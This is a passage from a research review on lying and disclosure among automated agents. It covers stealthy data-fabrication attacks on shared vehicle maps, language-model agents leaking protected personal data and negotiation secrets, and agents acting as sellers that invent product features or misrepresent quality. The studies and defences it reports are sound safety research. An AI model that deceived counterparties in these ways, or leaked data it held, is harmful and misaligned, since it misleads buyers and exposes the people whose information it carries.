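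To catch such attacks, Zhang and colleagues had each car share a map that marked every area as free, occupied or unknown. A car that appears in an area another vehicle has marked as free is suspicious, and so is an area marked as occupied where the combined picture shows nothing. Their headline result is that this caught 91.5 percent of attacks with under 3 percent false alarms, but their breakdown for the simulated attacks is lower, at 81 to 84 percent for the main types. The attackers in these tests could falsify their own maps to match their lies. The method needs at least one honest car with a view of the spot, and it can identify the attacker by majority vote only if honest cars outnumber attackers.

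An attacker can avoid this check by slightly shifting the apparent position of a real object. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, shifted a real car's apparent position by no more than half a meter at a time. The old and new positions overlap, so the maps hardly conflict. But several small shifts in the same direction can make the receiver's software predict that the car is about to change lanes.

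The researchers set each check to raise false alarms in 5 percent of honest cases, so flagging cases at random at that rate would catch 5 percent of attacks. The existing checks they tested on driving scenarios caught at most 13 percent. In a driving simulator where the targeted car could react, the car braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs. In a separate test that shifted a stopped car out of the targeted car's path, the targeted car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

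Their new check examines the data for each object that could affect the car's driving, instead of averaging over the whole scene. It caught 58 to 84 percent of the attacks in simulated data and about half of those in data recorded on real roads. It also flagged all 22 runs in the driving simulator. But it relies mainly on the attacker exaggerating the strength of its false data. In tests on single moments, attacks without this exaggeration succeeded in 42 to 68 percent of cases instead of 75 to 94 percent, and the check caught only 9 to 15 percent of these attempts. An attacker that knew about the check could therefore usually escape it by not exaggerating, though its attacks would succeed less often.

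Other recent defenses change which evidence the receiver combines:

- *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes ROBOSAC, in which a car compares its own view with pictures built from random groups of its neighbors. It looks for a group that contains no attackers. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that ROBOSAC caught no more than 5 percent of their small shifts.
- *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption that any other car is reliable. Its method estimates how many cars are malicious and how likely each one is to be honest, then filters out the suspects.
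- *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) addresses attackers who keep lying about one or two objects and tell the truth about the rest. It keeps the evidence about each object separate, so a sender cannot make up for a false pedestrian by reporting a hundred parked cars correctly. IPEK deals with a similar trick by making important lies more costly.

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one shared object in a thousand is false, and a check catches 80 percent of false objects but also flags 5 percent of true ones. For every 1,000 objects, it raises on average about 50 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones, so fewer than 2 percent of alarms are correct. Such an alarm could justify slowing down or looking again, but not excluding the sender.

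### Liars who choose their moment

Most of the simulated attackers follow a fixed rule. The attackers in Minhas and colleagues' simulation always lie, while those in Abasıkeleş-Turgut's lie at set times or when an event is serious enough. The 2026 perception attack adapts to traffic, but it aims to cause dangerous driving. None of these attackers weighs the minutes it could save against the risk of losing its reputation, as a commercial operator would. An operator also has strong reasons to avoid causing crashes, so it is more likely to lie about a blocked road than to leave a pedestrian out of its report.

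The calculation for B shows how much this could matter. Suppose the same 5 percent of senders now lie on only one clear road in ten, when it would shorten their own trip. A clear road then produces a false warning only 0.5 percent of the time, and a single report makes a hazard

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.67

or 67 percent likely. When these senders lied all the time, one report left B at 17 percent and it stayed on the road, so a lone lie gained them nothing. Now B takes the detour every time. B is right to do so, because it saves 20 minutes in two cases out of three and loses 5 in the third. Occasional lies can therefore keep working even if B knows exactly how common they are.

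## Experiments: what language-model agents disclose to other agents

The simulated liars described so far followed rules that researchers wrote, but language models have no such rules. An operator gives its agent instructions, some private information and perhaps a goal, and the model's training largely determines how much of that information the agent includes in its messages. Researchers have to run the models and read their messages to find out how much they disclose.

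### The interval game with language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play car A in the interval game. Each prompt gave the model the exact value of x, its bias b and the payoffs, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used 200 values of x, five biases from 0 to 0.12, and three prompt wordings: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximize its own payoff, and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. Including some extra conditions, they collected 39,569 messages. They excluded one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from the pooled results because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

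In equilibrium, a biased sender can convey only which of a few coarse intervals contains x, but the models conveyed much more. In the table, a score of 1 means that the messages determine x exactly, and 0 means that they carry no information about it.

| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Most that an equilibrium allows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
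| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.5 |

People also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium allows in laboratory versions of the game, so this is not peculiar to software.

The models mostly added their bias, b, to the true value, x. When b was 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reported figures were within 0.002 of x + b. A third of these messages were written under the prompt that stressed honesty, so nearly all of that third must have included the bias too. Whether this counts as lying is less clear, because most messages were bare numbers and the receiver's task was to choose a number. A message of "0.42" could be a false claim that x is 0.42 or an open suggestion to choose 0.42.

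Either way, the exaggeration gained the models nothing. The receiver was a statistical formula that the researchers had fitted to 160 other messages from the same model with the same bias, along with the true values of x, so it corrected for consistent exaggeration. Suppose x is 0.30, b is 0.12, and the model always reports x + b, which here is 0.42. The formula subtracts the 0.12 and responds with 0.30. The sender's target was 0.42, so it loses 0.12², or 0.0144, the same as if it had always reported x truthfully.

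A receiver that took the report at face value would have responded with 0.42, and the sender would have lost nothing. Car B is more like that receiver when it meets a stranger, because it has no earlier messages to help it correct for exaggeration. So the result shows that constant exaggeration is useless against a receiver with a long record of the sender, but not that it would be useless at a first meeting.

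### Ability and inclination

The models could have revealed too much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium, or because they could but tended not to play it. To separate these explanations, Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a hint that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and gave the number of intervals. The model still had to find the boundaries.

The four models built for step-by-step reasoning could often do this, while the four without it almost never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 percent. None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium without the hint, although they correctly answered 41 of 45 test questions about what each side wanted.

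The models seem to have the ability but not the inclination, though the evidence for ability is limited because the formula for the boundaries is standard and they may have recalled it from their training data. The researchers also tried a false hint that gave two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests that it had done some of the calculation. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

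The study does not show what the same models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. In this game, vagueness hurts the sender as well as the receiver, so the models did better by revealing everything to a receiver that could correct for their bias. Following the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

With b at 0.01, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's messages named a correct interval. The researchers nearly published the opposite finding because their original program took the first number in each message as a value of x. It read "Interval 7" as 7, so the model appeared to convey very little. The researchers found the error only when they checked the text of the messages.

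### Telling a model that the recipient is an agent

In the interval game, the sender has one number and a stated reason to misreport it. A deployed agent more often holds personal data, some of which it should not share. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested whether models guard such data less carefully when the recipient is another agent.

The researchers wrote 222 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each gave the model a made-up record, a policy on what it could share, and a request, such as to pull up everything on a patient. They varied one sentence in the prompt, which described the recipient as either a human user of a secure portal or an automated agent in a chain of agents. They also varied the reply format between ordinary text and JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. Four models produced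 3,464 replies. The table gives the percentage that contained protected data.

| Format and recipient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Large | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, to a human | 89.2 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 83.3 |
| Text, to an agent | 96.4 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| JSON, to a human | 80.2 | 91.4 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 82.6 |
| JSON, to an agent | 90.5 | 90.5 | 59.9 | 92.5 | 83.1 |

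In ordinary text, the leak rate rose from 83.3 to 94.8 percent when the recipient was an agent. These rates are high because the researchers designed the requests to extract data. On requests not designed that way, the models leaked data 12 percent of the time. The paper gives only an overall rate for those requests, so it is not clear whether naming an agent as the recipient would raise it.

In JSON, the recipient's effect on the average leak rate almost disappeared (82.6 versus 83.1 percent). But Claude leaked about 10 percentage points more to an agent and Llama about 10 points less, and these large changes offset each other in the average. The results therefore don't show that a structured format protects data in general.

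The description of the agent also made the recipient sound technical, which alone could have led the model to disclose more. To check this, El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data process. In 100 scenarios, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 data fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Both increases over the ordinary user were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not (p = 0.259, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in four if there were no real difference). The same test on Llama found no significant effect, even though Llama had shown the largest increase in the main experiment.

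The researchers suspect that training causes the effect, because human raters penalize a model for disclosing personal data to people and rarely see it talk to other agents. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. All four models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so current agents may show an effect in the same direction but probably not the same percentages.

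### Negotiations in which the secret matters

An agent usually gains nothing by handing over a patient's record, but in a negotiation, private facts are often the reason a party wants what it wants, which makes them harder to keep out of the conversation. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) presents 200 such negotiations, each with three to seven agents. In one, the parties have to agree on how to connect renewable power to a grid. A commissioner wants a quick deal because they know that a secret data centre will soon raise demand, but revealing this would breach a non-disclosure agreement. In the example run, the commissioner's agent told the head of a utility that there were urgent pressures and a very large project on the way.

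Agents could send private or group messages and make formal proposals for up to ten rounds. In half of the tests, the prompt listed the facts that the agent must not disclose and the penalty for disclosing them, while in the other half the agent had to judge for itself what to keep secret. GPT-5 then read the transcript and decided whether each secret could be inferred from it.

| Model | Secrets leaked, no instruction | Secrets leaked, told not to disclose |
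|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1 percent as GPT-5's rate when told not to disclose, but its results table shows 25.0 percent.)

Most of these leaks were hints. When told not to disclose its secrets, GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5 percent of them. The method probably overstates how much a rival would learn from the hints, because the judge was asked specific questions such as "can you infer that this person has a financial interest in the project?" A rival would first have to think of the question, though one that did might need only a hint.

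The agents rarely reached a deal. All parties accepted the same proposal in 13.5 percent of GPT-4's negotiations without the instruction and in 5.3 percent of GPT-5's. Claude and Llama never reached agreement. Juneja and colleagues therefore also scored how many of the stated requirements the last proposal met, and found that this score tended to rise with the share of secrets leaked. They read this as a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest scores, so a better negotiator can apparently do well on both. The researchers also designed the tasks to be solvable if everyone knew all the secrets, which makes disclosure more useful than it might be in an ordinary negotiation.

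### Longer conversations and fuller answers

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which most private facts have nothing to do with the task. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 recorded facts on matters such as health, money and housing. In each dialogue, an agent for one of them talked with an agent in another role, such as a landlord or a psychiatrist. Pairing each person with the nine others across 49 tasks gave 4,410 dialogues. GPT-5 had labeled each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task. For example, a diagnosis may be appropriate to share with a psychiatrist but not with a landlord.

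The researchers tested seven small and medium-sized open models for *completeness*, the share of the necessary facts that the agent conveyed, and *leakage*, the share of the inappropriate facts that it stated in full. Over six turns, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning leaked the most, stating 4.0 percent of the inappropriate facts while conveying 40.5 percent of the necessary ones. Llama 3.1 8B leaked 0.9 percent and conveyed 25.7 percent.

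Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but by "capable" they mean scoring higher on completeness, not being larger or more skilled in general. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen models leaked more than the 30-billion-parameter one. A model that says more will score higher on both completeness and leakage, so talkativeness may explain part of the link.

The headline increase of "up to 3×" in longer conversations also applied to only one of the three models compared. When conversations went from one turn to six, leakage by the small Qwen reasoning model tripled, from about 1.6 to 4.9 percent. It rose by 40 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from a very low level, and did not change for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. (One table in the paper lists rates ten times as high, but the lower ones match its other results.) In the six-turn conversations, most models' leak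 rates peaked in the first or second turn. An operator would therefore reduce leaks more by controlling the opening messages than by shortening conversations.

### Claims and checks of protection

In all these experiments, the sender could not take back what it disclosed. The NDAI proposal removes that risk by deleting the negotiation if there is no deal, so an inventor's agent should disclose everything with this protection and nothing without it. But a language model can't detect what hardware it is running on and has only the text it is given. Bottazzi and Park tested which text it acts on.

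Ten models played the seller's agent for ten inventions. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and a judge model scored how much the reply gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. There were four conditions:

- The prompt said that there was no trusted execution environment (TEE) and that messages might leak.
- The prompt said that the agent was inside a TEE.
- The prompt made the same claim and told the agent to check the attestation, and the check passed.
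- The prompt was the same as in the previous condition, but the check failed.

Five repeats of each case gave 2,000 runs. Mean disclosure was 0.303 without protection, 0.445 with the claim alone, 0.468 when the check passed and 0.091 when it failed.

| Model | No protection | Claim only | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
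| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Average disclosure was almost the same after a passed check as after a bare claim, but that average again combines opposite reactions. Seven models disclosed more after a passed check and three disclosed less. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for most of the decline. Without them, the average rises from 0.39 to 0.54. These two disclosed nothing in more than half of their runs with a passed check. Compared with "claim only", the "check passed" condition also adds a tool and an instruction to use it, and either might have made these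 two models disclose less.

The fairest comparison is between passed and failed checks, because the prompts are identical. All ten models disclosed more when the check passed than when it failed. They also disclosed less after a failed check than with no protection, which is sensible because a false claim of security is more suspicious than an honest warning that there is none.

Bottazzi and Park call the models "partially gullible" because an unproven claim raised disclosure by almost half. That seems a little harsh, because the claim was in the system prompt, which normally comes from the agent's own operator, and an agent has to trust its operator to some extent. The experiment didn't test whether the models also disclose more when the buyer's agent makes the claim, which is the case that matters for agents with no prior relationship.

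The checks were simulated. No run took place inside a TEE, and the tool returned prepared text that reported a valid or failed attestation. The researchers correctly note that a real result would also reach the model as text, but this means the model doesn't verify anything itself. Whoever controls the tool's output can make it report a pass, so the operator needs ordinary software outside the model to check the hardware's signature.

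### Limiting what each recipient gets

The simplest defence against leaks is an instruction. In *MAGPIE*, telling agents what to keep secret cut leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Loose Lips*, a prompt that told agents to consider whether each fact suited the recipient and the task cut leaks by about 61 percent, while completeness stayed at about a third. The difference in leak reduction probably reflects the tasks. Arguing for a quick deal without hinting at the reason for the hurry is harder than leaving a diagnosis out of a conversation about rent.

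A stricter defence puts a filter between the agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) examine how an agent entitled to a fact may pass it to another that isn't. They ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. In a hierarchy of seven agents, the protected fact reached an agent outside the original pair in about half of the runs, without any attack. The software connecting the agents mattered even more. With the same model and scenarios, leak rates ranged from 0.3 to 43 percent across eight widely used frameworks.

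Their filter looks for protected facts in each message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes the rest. In 405 test scenarios, it cut the share of forbidden facts that got through from 96.7 to 29.25 percent. Removing every detected fact, regardless of recipient, cut that share to 28.3 percent, but let through only 20.5 percent of the permitted facts, compared with 94.1 percent for the filter. The figures for permitted facts are based on just 303 permitted facts out of nearly 35,000, from ten scenarios.

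Almost all the remaining leaks were facts that the filter had failed to recognize. It missed far more context-dependent facts, such as a legal strategy, than names or account numbers. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MNC*. In their system, the application's developer lists the possible messages for each kind of request, and the system sends the least revealing one that still lets the recipient do its job. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting would send a free time but not mention the medical appointment that rules out the others. Each message carries a label stating who may use it, for what, for how long, and whether they may store it or pass it on.

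The researchers tested this on the *MAGPIE* tasks with three small models, using 600 runs for each method. To measure privacy, they had five attack programs guess a private fact from the agents' internal messages. They then calculated how much more often the best program was right than it would have been from the public result alone.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
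| Agents share freely | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Least revealing message | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| The same, with a limit on the total revealed over time | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| The same, with a trusted intermediary for hard cases | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

The basic version improved both privacy and results. The gain in results may come from the structured format, which is possibly easier for small models to use, rather than from saying less. Another method in the study rewrote messages into a similarly short form without the labels, and it completed only 32.5 percent of the tasks. Adding the limit on total disclosure to the basic version removed about half of the gain, and adding the intermediary as well removed nearly all of it.

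These defences have a further limit between rival operators. A filter can control what leaves X's agent, but X cannot make Y's software obey the labels on a message once it is inside Y's system. For that, X would need a contract with Y, or a shared platform such as a TEE that runs the filter for both.

### Whether saying more is a fault

Full disclosure can benefit both sides. In the interval game, agents that cannot hide what they know avoid the vagueness that hurts both sender and receiver. Disclosing too little also has drawbacks. Before their attestation study, Bottazzi and Park tried protected negotiations in Diplomacy, a board game that depends on secret alliances. The models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although the researchers had expected more alliances.

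However, the receiver in that game can't use what it learns to hurt the sender, whereas a seller that learns a buyer's limit can charge the full amount. A buyer's agent that reveals its limit may well close more deals, so an operator that counts only completed deals would mistake this fault for good performance.

Much of the extra disclosure also does not help agents cooperate. With the privacy prompt in *Loose Lips*, agents shared less than half as many inappropriate facts and just as many necessary ones. Agents told instead to complete the task at all costs conveyed about 17 percent more of the necessary facts but leaked 39 percent more of the inappropriate ones.

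The attestation results suggest that failing to match disclosure to the risk is as much a problem as disclosing too much. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half of an invention after a warning that its messages might leak. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only a quarter after a successful check, although the theory calls for full disclosure in that case. The experiment scored only the first reply, so it would understate disclosure by a model that shares information in stages. An operator can't correct both errors by making its agent generally more open or more discreet.

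Some tasks do require the private information itself. Xu and colleagues built 400 cases in which a safe, uninformative message was often not enough to complete the task. Agents that shared freely completed 86.5 percent of the cases but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 percent. When agents sent the least revealing messages, exposure fell to 4.2 percent and completion to 68.4 percent. With a trusted intermediary that could see the private facts and return only an answer, agents completed 80.4 percent and exposed forbidden information in 1.6 percent. They needed the intermediary in about two out of five cases, so two rival operators would first have to find one they both trust.

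## Experiments: when language-model agents trust, check and are deceived

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents pay to check what their partners say. Every check costs money, so an agent that stops checking accepts the risk that its partner is unreliable. Asking a language model whether it trusts a partner reveals little, because it can answer yes and still check everything the partner says.

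### Paying a coin to check a teammate

The experiment is an escape-room game with four players, A to D. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when a player submits a password made of all four answers. Players can see who endorses an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, a player can wait, spend one of its four coins to see and solve another player's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the player who submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game kills a player at random. Players who escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

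Copies of one language model played A, B and C, while D followed a script that determined when it would be wrong. The others could only infer D's errors when someone got a different answer to D's puzzle or died after submitting a password.

Some models check often, no matter who their partner is. To separate trust from this general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the combined number of checks A, B and C made per game, and the share of those checks aimed at D's puzzle. It excludes games in which D was wrong.

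| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 only | Aimed at D, no memory | Aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
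| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checks by 58 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks by 41 percent from a low starting point. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its checks by 8 percent, which could be chance. The samples are small: five runs with a reliable D, ten runs of eleven games for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games for each model without memory.

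After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. The two Claude models kept spreading theirs over the whole team, including players that had never been wrong, and Sonnet behaved almost exactly as it did with a faultless partner. Failures after three good games affected both Claude models more clearly, raising Sonnet's checks from 2.20 to 2.87 and Opus's from 1.33 to 2.51.

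Two consecutive failures damaged D's reputation more than two separated ones. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D, compared with 24 percent when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. This is odd, because the separated pattern includes the more recent failure. Chen suggests that the cause is the running summary each model carries from game to game, because two consecutive failures support the simple conclusion that D is unreliable, while two separated ones rarely do. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the summaries. The timing of the failures mostly affected D's reputation, as Opus and Sonnet made about as many checks under either pattern and their scores hardly differed.

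Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never came to trust anyone, had the lowest score in all six scenarios. It averaged between 0.69 and 1.17 coins, while GPT-5.1, the highest scorer, averaged between 2.60 and 3.80. In the scenarios with failures, 99 percent of Gemini's deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. The game is designed to penalize hesitation, so this doesn't show that constant checking is a bad policy everywhere. Trust also wasn't necessary for a good score. GPT-5.4 mini formed little trust but outscored both Claude models when D was always right, because it checked so little to begin with.

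All these players shared one goal and D gained nothing from its errors, so the others only had to judge its competence. A rival firm's agent might answer correctly for ten games to profit from a lie in the eleventh, and the models that cut their checks fastest would be the easiest to exploit. Checking less also weakens deterrence, because an agent that cuts its checks by 85 percent needs a penalty almost seven times as large to deter the same lie.

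### Choosing which claims to check

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, gave the sender a reason to mislead. A sender agent described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each with 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver agent could check only half of the attributes, and had to pay for each check out of a small budget. It then estimated all of them. The sender gained if the receiver overrated some attributes and judged others accurately, and it paid a penalty if a check exposed a false claim. Five models played both roles, with 90 cases for each pairing. These are the results for receivers in the 12-attribute version:

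| Receiver | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The score is accuracy minus a deduction for checks, apart from rounding. All five receiver models were about equally accurate, so their scores differed almost entirely because of the deduction. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one without step-by-step reasoning, was as accurate as GPT-5 mini, but its deduction was almost four times as large. Results were similar in the version with 24 attributes.

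Distrust also led to errors. GPT-5 mini disbelieved more true claims than any other receiver. In the 12-attribute version, the true claims it disbelieved carried 22 percent of the total weight in its score.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be bad receivers. Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash fit this pattern, since one was good only at sending and the other only at receiving. But GPT-5 mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. With only five models tested, I would not put much weight on the trade-off.

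The researchers also varied how much the receiver could verify, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. With no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the inventions nearly stopped, but the sender left out unfavorable attributes. In theory, unravelling should then lead the sender to disclose everything, but here each claim had a cost, which gave even an honest sender a reason to stay silent.

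Simple advice improved one receiver's results. The researchers worked out which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent, then put those figures in Grok's prompt with a spending cap. In the 24-attribute version, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19 percent and its score rose by 6 percent. With 12 attributes, its score rose by less than 1 percent. The advised receiver got the senders' original messages, so the senders could not adapt to the change in its checking.

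### Fake sellers in a used-car market

In a market, buyers can also consult sellers' ratings. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars over 50 rounds. Depending on the run, one deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers, and advertised poor cars as better ones in a different writing style for each identity. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, while a car in mint condition sold for at least $42,500. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. The deceiver replaced any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8, so whitewashing was unusually advantageous in this market.

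With three fake sellers, the deceiver took less than 5 percent of all revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model played the buyers. Bids also fell, from about ten per round with three fake sellers to six with nine. Part of that drop was sensible, since only three honest sellers remained.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while fake sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers saw this gap but did not use it systematically. Even so, the nine fake sellers, who made up three quarters of the market, took at most 17 percent of the revenue, so each earned a small fraction of what an honest seller did. The published results cover only markets with visible ratings, so they do not show how much the ratings helped or how much buyers relied on prices and descriptions.

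Buyers did better with a longer prompt that listed typical prices for each level of quality, warned them that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description against the rating and their own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent without reducing trade much. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The researchers also trained a small model to spot the deceiver, but training raised its detection rate only from 88 to 92 percent. Each setting in the main experiment had just three runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

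Buyers in another simulated market overlooked a clue in the prices. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four customers of an expert service. Car repair is a good example, because a customer often can't tell whether a big repair was necessary. In the simulation, a small repair costs the seller 2 and a big one costs 6, and only the big one fixes a big problem.

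If customers can see which repair they get, a seller that charges 3 for the small repair and 7 for the big one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong repair. A seller that charges 3 and 9 earns more from the big repair and will recommend it to everyone. The GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices instead of comparing these margins, as a careful customer would. Over 16 rounds, markets did no better when customers could see the repair than when they couldn't.

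Letting customers recognize sellers they had used before had small and inconsistent effects. Both measures worked more reliably in earlier experiments with human players. A liability rule that forced sellers to fix the problem brought every customer into the market, though Erlei and Meub tested it only in single-round markets. Instructing the sellers to care about fairness or total welfare removed most of the fraud, but a customer can't choose the instructions of another firm's agent.

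### Deposits on individual claims

Liability requires someone to establish what went wrong. A deposit can serve the same purpose as liability for a single claim if the buyer discovers the truth soon after paying. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), using GPT-4o to play ten sellers and ten buyers in five runs of ten rounds each.

A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore earned $4 from a high-quality product and $6 from a low-quality one sold as high-quality. In one version of the market, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, a seller could also attach a *warrant*, an $8 deposit that the seller lost if a buyer challenged the claim and proved it false. A challenge cost the buyer $1.

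If p is the chance of a challenge, a false claim with a warrant earns 6 − 8p on average. Honesty is better when

6 − 8p < 4, which means p > 1/4

A deceived buyer gains $7 by challenging, so a much higher rate of challenges is realistic. *Capability Advertisement* makes a similar point about agents that overstate their abilities.

 According to the model in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), overclaiming collapses once screening costs more than overclaiming gains.

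With ratings alone, buyers received an average of 45.8 misrepresented products per run, or 13 percent of sales. With warrants available, the number fell to 14.0, or 3 percent of a larger volume of sales. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

The comparison is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. GPT-4o was much more honest than a seller that cared only about profit, which would have lied every time to earn $54 a round from nine mislabeled products instead of $16 from four good ones.

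Because of the same feature, a seller could have left the warrant off its false listings, sold them anyway and kept the full $6. The deposit's effect on profit therefore can't fully explain why sellers lied less when warrants were available. Sellers may have responded to the rules as the prompt described them, without looking for this loophole.

In further runs, sellers could exchange messages and received news of higher fees, a price war or mounting debts. With ratings alone, misrepresented sales fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, a bigger drop than the warrants had produced. Adding warrants cut them to 0 under higher fees and to 1.0 under debt. In the price war, they fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that thin margins reduce the advantage of honesty.

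### Penalties based on complaints

Many false claims are harder to disprove than a false product label. A buyer may never find out whether a shirt is organic, and the marketplace receives only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed their reputation penalty for this situation. The penalty grows with the seller's rating, and they tested it on language-model sellers that wrote listings for products from real catalogs.

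When the sellers had to compete for sales, they invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, despite an instruction to be truthful. Of the six wordings of the instruction tried, only a warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation helped much. It worked only on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still invented almost half of the features they added.

Sellers gained by inventing features in a separate test, where four models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and a false one for the same product. When the false listing had one invented feature, Gemma 3 27B chose it 80 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B chose it almost every time. The buyers had no way to check the features, and choosing the listing with more of them is reasonable if most advertised features are real. In a market where most added features are false, it would usually leave buyers without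 the feature they chose the product for.

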